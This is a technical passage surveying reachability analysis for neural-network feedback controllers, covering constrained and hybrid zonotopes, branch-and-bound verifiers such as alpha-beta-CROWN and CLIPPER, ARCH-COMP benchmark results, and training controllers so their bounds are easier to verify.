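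The second step starts from this set, keeps all its variables and equations, and adds four variables and three equations. The result after t steps is therefore the same set that the unrolled linear program permits, with no wrapping.

| Step | Area of exact set | Area of constrained zonotope | Area of smallest box around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 5.06 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 5.78 | 12.1 |

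All the excess in the third column comes from the triangles. Much of the excess in the last column comes from the box, which constrained zonotopes do not require.

The set's description grows with every step, as in unrolling. For the quadrotor controller from the Reach-SDP tests, which has 64 hidden neurons, 12 steps could add as many as 3,072 variables and 2,304 equations. Zhang and Xu suggest replacing the set with a simpler enclosing one when its description becomes too large, but this brings back some of the wrapping.

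### Testing for a collision

To check safety, one intersects the reachable set with the unsafe set. If both are constrained zonotopes, so is their intersection. It combines the variables and equations of both sets and adds one equation for each state variable, so that both sets describe the same point. The intersection is empty if no solution of these equations has all its entries between −1 and 1. A linear program can check this by minimizing the largest absolute value among the solution's entries. If the minimum exceeds 1, the system cannot be in the unsafe set at that step.

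If the unsafe set for the toy system after one step is the square [0.5, 1.5] × [0.5, 1.5], the smallest value is 22/21, about 1.05, so the system is safe. The test needs one linear program for each time step and each unsafe set. A value of 1 or less is inconclusive because the computed reachable set includes the triangles' error.

### The exact version and its results

Zhang and Xu's exact version cuts the set in two at each unstable neuron, along the plane where the neuron's input is zero, instead of using triangles. It sets the neuron's output to zero in the part with negative inputs and leaves the value unchanged in the other part. Each cut adds one variable and one equation to each part. The reachable set becomes a union of constrained zonotopes, and the safety test becomes exact but requires a linear program for each zonotope.

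Zhang and Xu tested both versions on the double integrator for five steps, using the controller and starting set from the 2021 experiments. They measured error against the exact set at the last step, so their figures are not directly comparable with errors measured against simulated states.

| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constrained zonotopes | 1.214 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes with triangles | 0.320 | 0.8 |
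| Reach-LP | 0.031 | 330 |
| Reach-LP, guided splitting | 0.891 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, guided splitting | 2,048.89 | 11 |

The exact method was about 46 times as fast as Reach-SDP without splitting. The version with triangles took ten times as long as Reach-LP without splitting, but its error was about 400 times smaller. Compared with Reach-LP with splitting, its error was 24 times smaller and it took about a third of the time, although the paper's text describes this as half. In another test, with an unsafe region close to the trajectories, only the two constrained-zonotope methods proved safety.

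These results are for a linear plant with two state variables and a network with ten hidden neurons. Exact computation is feasible at this size because the starting square is small and most neurons keep the same sign across it. The triangle version's error of 0.8 also depends on the small size, since it comes from relaxing only a few neurons over five steps. Zhang and Xu also extended the method to nonlinear plants by enclosing the curvature of the plant's equations in another constrained zonotope, and tested this on an oscillator for two steps. The sets this extension produces are over-approximations even when the network part is exact.

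### Hybrid zonotopes

A constrained zonotope is convex, but an exact reachable set need not be. In the toy system, the exact sets after one and two steps are convex. After three steps, the set has a dent where its boundary runs from (−1, −1) up to (0, −1/3) and then down to (0.25, −0.5). Any single convex set that contains the exact set must also include the dent.

A *hybrid zonotope* can describe such a set as a single object. It has the same form as a constrained zonotope, except that some entries of ξ must be −1 or 1. Each choice of values for these binary variables gives one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is a union of up to 2ⁿ constrained zonotopes.

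*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds the graph of a ReLU from three copies of one parallelogram. The first copy overlaps the second in the flat part of the graph and the third in the sloped part. One binary variable selects which overlap to use. A network with n neurons needs 4n continuous variables, n binary variables and 3n equations.

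This set contains every pair (x, π(x)) of a state and its control over a large box. The next state, Ax + Bπ(x), is a linear function of the pair, so each step of the closed loop can be computed by restricting the pairs to states in the current reachable set and multiplying by the plant's matrices. Every step can use the same description of the network. After t steps, the reachable set has tn more binary variables than the starting set, so the number of binary variables grows linearly with time.

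Ortiz and colleagues tested this on the double integrator with a network of 12 neurons, starting from the same square as the Reach-SDP test. Only 32 of the network's 4,096 possible activation patterns occurred over the training region. Over five steps, only 8 of the roughly 10¹⁸ combinations of the 60 binary variables satisfied the equations. The exact set at the last step was therefore a union of at most 8 polytopes, and it lay inside the goal square. A larger network, with 40 neurons and two inputs, had 829 patterns out of about 10¹² possible ones.

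Ortiz and colleagues report the sizes of the sets but no running times. Running time is hard to predict from size because, even with a compact description, finding the set's largest position or checking whether it touches an obstacle requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. The small counts of 8 and 32 explain why this can be quick for two state variables, but it may not be for six.

### What happens when the binary variables are relaxed

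In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu developed a different exact description for linear plants at about the same time. Their algorithm splits the set at each neuron and then takes the union of the two parts. In the worst case, the number of binary variables grows exponentially with the number of neurons, reaching 4,095 for 12 neurons. To reduce this number, they let some binary variables take any value from −1 to 1, which gives a larger but simpler set.

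In the toy system, relaxing the one binary variable in their description gives the exact triangle of area 3 after one step. Relaxing the binary variable in Ortiz and colleagues' smaller description gives only the triangle relaxation, whose result is the quadrilateral of area 4.5. The larger description has a tighter relaxation because it is built by computing the two images before joining them.

Zhang and Xu state as a theorem that relaxing all the binary variables always gives the convex hull of the reachable set. This holds for one neuron but fails for some networks with two. Suppose two neurons output ReLU(z) and ReLU(z − 0.5), with z in [−1, 1]. When the first output is 0.75, the second is 0.25. The relaxation also allows the pair (0.75, 0), which lies outside the convex hull of the true outputs.

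But the relaxed set contains this pair. Relaxing the first neuron's binary variable adds a mixture of the case z = 1, with weight 0.75, and the case z = −1, with weight 0.25. In this mixture, the first output is 0.75 and the second neuron's input is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0, so the second output is 0. The relaxed set is still sound, but it is not guaranteed to be the tightest convex set.

### Relaxing only the smallest triangles

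A method can also keep some neurons exact and relax the others. In March 2026, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a rule for choosing them. It works as follows:

1. Compute bounds l and u on every neuron's input at every time step with CROWN.
2. Give each unstable neuron the score −lu/2, which is the area of its triangle.
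3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores exact, up to a chosen limit on the number of binary variables.
4. Replace all the other unstable neurons with their triangles.

The result is a constrained zonotope if the limit is zero, and it is exact if the limit is at least the number of unstable neurons. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, because it only replaces triangles with the ReLU graphs inside them. This rule ranks neurons across all layers and time steps together, whereas earlier methods ranked them one layer at a time.

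Over two steps of the toy system, the neuron's triangle has area 2 at the first step and 1.5 at the second. If the neuron can be kept exact at only one step, the rule chooses the first, and the final set has area 3.75. Keeping it exact at the second step instead would give 4.13. Relaxing it at both steps gives 5.06, and the exact set has area 2.63. The rule makes the better choice here, but it is a heuristic, because a triangle's area measures the error at the neuron itself, and later weights may magnify or cancel that error.

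Zhang and Xu represented both the plant and the controller with recurrent networks, which they trained to imitate linear systems, including the double integrator and a pair of carts connected by springs. The guarantee therefore covers the network model of the plant, and extending it to the real carts would require a bound on the model's error. In the cart example, which has four state variables, only 9 neurons were unstable after five steps. A limit of 9 gave the exact set, and a limit of 2 gave a visibly larger one. The paper gives no running times, so it doesn't show how the limit affects speed.

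### Branch and bound

Exact sets describe everywhere the system can go. Often one needs to prove only a single property, such as that the cart's velocity stays above some value, and most of that detail is unnecessary. *Branch and bound* refines a relaxation only where it is too loose to show whether the property holds. Solvers for mixed-integer programs work this way, solving a linear program at each stage. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace the linear program with CROWN's faster bounds.

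Li and colleagues describe the procedure that α,β-CROWN usually follows for control problems:

1. Search for a counterexample by moving many sample states towards a violation with gradient descent. If one state violates the property, the property is false.
2. If the search finds none, bound the relevant quantity over the whole region. If the bound proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region into two parts and bound each one. Discard the parts where the bound proves the property, and split the others again.
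4. Continue searching for counterexamples in the smaller parts. Stop when no parts remain, when a counterexample appears, or when time runs out.

If time runs out, the answer is "unknown". A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once, which is the main reason for using CROWN here instead of a linear-programming solver.

One can split a region of states by cutting a cell in half. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. Another uses the affine bound aᵀx + b that CROWN has just computed, and cuts the side i with the largest value of |aᵢ| times its length. The bound changes most along this side, so halving it is likely to help most. Li and colleagues say that this rule usually works better, but not always.

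One can also split a neuron into two cases, off and on. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle. Its input also has a fixed sign in each case, which the proof must use but CROWN's substitution ignores. In the toy system, when the neuron is off, the position after one step is z = x₁ + x₂. Here z cannot be positive, but maximizing it over the whole square gives 2. β-CROWN corrects this by using the known inequality −z ≥ 0 to bound z above by z − βz for any β ≥ 0. Setting β = 1 gives a bound of 0, which is exact. In larger networks, β-CROWN uses gradient descent to search for good values of β and the slopes α together.

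Splitting neurons can take far fewer splits than splitting cells. To prove that the toy system's velocity stays above −1.1 after one step, the bound of −2 for the whole square is too loose. Splitting the neuron once gives a bound of −1 in both cases, which completes the proof, while cutting cells along their longest side takes nine splits. One neuron split also proves that the velocity never falls below −1. No finite number of cell splits can prove this, because the neuron remains unstable in whichever cell contains the corner (1, −1).

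For larger networks, cutting cells can be more efficient than splitting neurons. Splitting neurons produces up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons, and unrolling multiplies n by the number of steps. Cutting cells makes many neurons stable at once, and the number of cells depends mainly on the number of state variables. A small controller unrolled over many steps may therefore be easier to verify with cells, even though they are less efficient in the toy system.

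### CLIPPER: splitting at any time step

In September 2026, *Closing the Loop* introduced CLIPPER, a solver that applies branch and bound to the whole unrolled closed loop, treating T copies of the plant and controller as one calculation. It can branch by splitting a state variable's range at any time step or by fixing whether a neuron is on or off. The 2021 partitioning method could split only the initial set.

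CLIPPER computes how strongly the final bound depends on each state variable and neuron, and splits on the one with the largest estimated improvement in the bound. After a split at one time step, it recomputes the boxes and relaxations for all later steps separately for each cell, because a bound computed for one cell is valid only for trajectories that pass through that cell.

Like CARV, it first computes each step's box from the previous one, and it bounds the step through the full unrolled calculation only if that box fails the safety or goal check.

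CLIPPER applies to linear and nonlinear plants. A linear plant adds no relaxation error, so every split can be used to reduce the error from the network. For a nonlinear plant, CLIPPER must also enclose the equations of motion. It computes upper and lower bounds at the points of a grid, then replaces them with one linear function above and one below. Splitting the range of a state variable makes these two functions tighter.

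### What CLIPPER solved

*Closing the Loop* reports results on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying control systems. Most of the problems involve nonlinear plants, and none uses the double integrator. CLIPPER "solved" ten, but in four of these the stated property is false, and a tool only had to compute reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight problems.

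The table gives the times in seconds for these eight. CORA is a toolbox that represents sets with zonotopes and related shapes. OvertPoly encodes the plant and controller as a mixed-integer program, so it handles only ReLU controllers.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Tora | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
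| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no proof | not supported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | not supported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | not supported |

CLIPPER was much faster than OvertPoly on every problem both could handle, but slower than CORA on the unicycle and the two navigation problems. CORA solved eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER solved every problem that any other tool in the comparison solved. No tool proved the quadrotor or spacecraft properties. The spacecraft has only four state variables, so even a problem with few variables can be hard.

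CORA had the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. The shape of the sets probably explains CORA's advantage on three of the problems. CLIPPER reports every reachable set as a box, and the vehicle's turning rotates the set, which makes wrapping worse. CLIPPER can compensate with more splits, but this takes time. *Closing the Loop* describes the boxes as the method's main limitation, which Reach-LP also had in 2021.

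Another test compared splitting at any time step with splitting only the initial set, using up to 96 cells in each case. On the unicycle, allowing splits at later steps reduced the final volume by a factor of about 1.4 and increased the time from 86 to 108 seconds. On the attitude problem, it reduced the volume by a factor of about 1.7 and increased the time from 2,272 to 2,619 seconds. These gains are modest, so most of CLIPPER's advantage over the mixed-integer solvers must come from faster bounds and parallel computation.

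The competition problems describe plants that move in continuous time. For the comparison, all tools used a version that advances in fixed steps and treats each rate of change as constant within a step. The proofs hold for this approximate model and do not cover what the real system does between steps.

Another solver from 2026, by Akinwande and colleagues, combines forward and backward sets for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. Like BReach-LP, it over-approximates the states that may lead to danger, but it also under-approximates the states that must lead to the goal. If this under-approximation contains the initial set, the system is certain to reach the goal.

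### Training controllers for tight bounds

All these methods analyze a fixed controller. If the designer can still change the weights, it may be easier to choose a controller that a simple method can verify.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains controllers in this way, reducing a weighted sum of penalties on the boxes that CROWN computes. One penalty is the distance from the boxes' centres to the goal, and another is the overlap with obstacles. A third penalizes looseness using the boxes' total volume, which is the product of each box's interval widths, summed over all time steps. A box can have a small volume if just one interval is very narrow, so this penalty does not guarantee a tight bound on every variable.

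The paper compares two unicycle controllers that behave similarly. The controller with a weight of 4 on the volume penalty had tighter boxes than the one with a weight of 0.05. The paper shows the boxes and trajectories only in plots, where no loss of control performance is visible. There could still be a small loss, because the paper doesn't give travel times, control effort or distances from the goal.

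In another unicycle experiment, an affine controller reached the goal and avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes touched an obstacle. The controller had no ReLUs to relax, so the looseness must have come from relaxing the plant's nonlinear motion and from drawing a box at every step. A ReLU controller with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, trained with the same penalties, had boxes that avoided both obstacles for all 24 steps. Its neurons add relaxation error, but they also give it more freedom to steer the vehicle along a path that is easier to verify.

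The largest experiment used a quadrotor with six state variables and small nonlinear terms for drag and for coupling between directions. The starting set was 1 wide in every position and velocity, whereas the tests of adaptive polytopes on a linear quadrotor had started from sets at most 0.1 wide. The boxes computed for the trained controller avoided two obstacles for 20 steps without any splitting. This suggests that training can sometimes make thousands of cells unnecessary, although the comparison is indirect because the plants and controllers differ.

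The penalties do not force the boxes to avoid the obstacles, so training can finish without a proof. In that case, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* suggests bounding several steps at once during training, or training separate controllers for different parts of the initial set.
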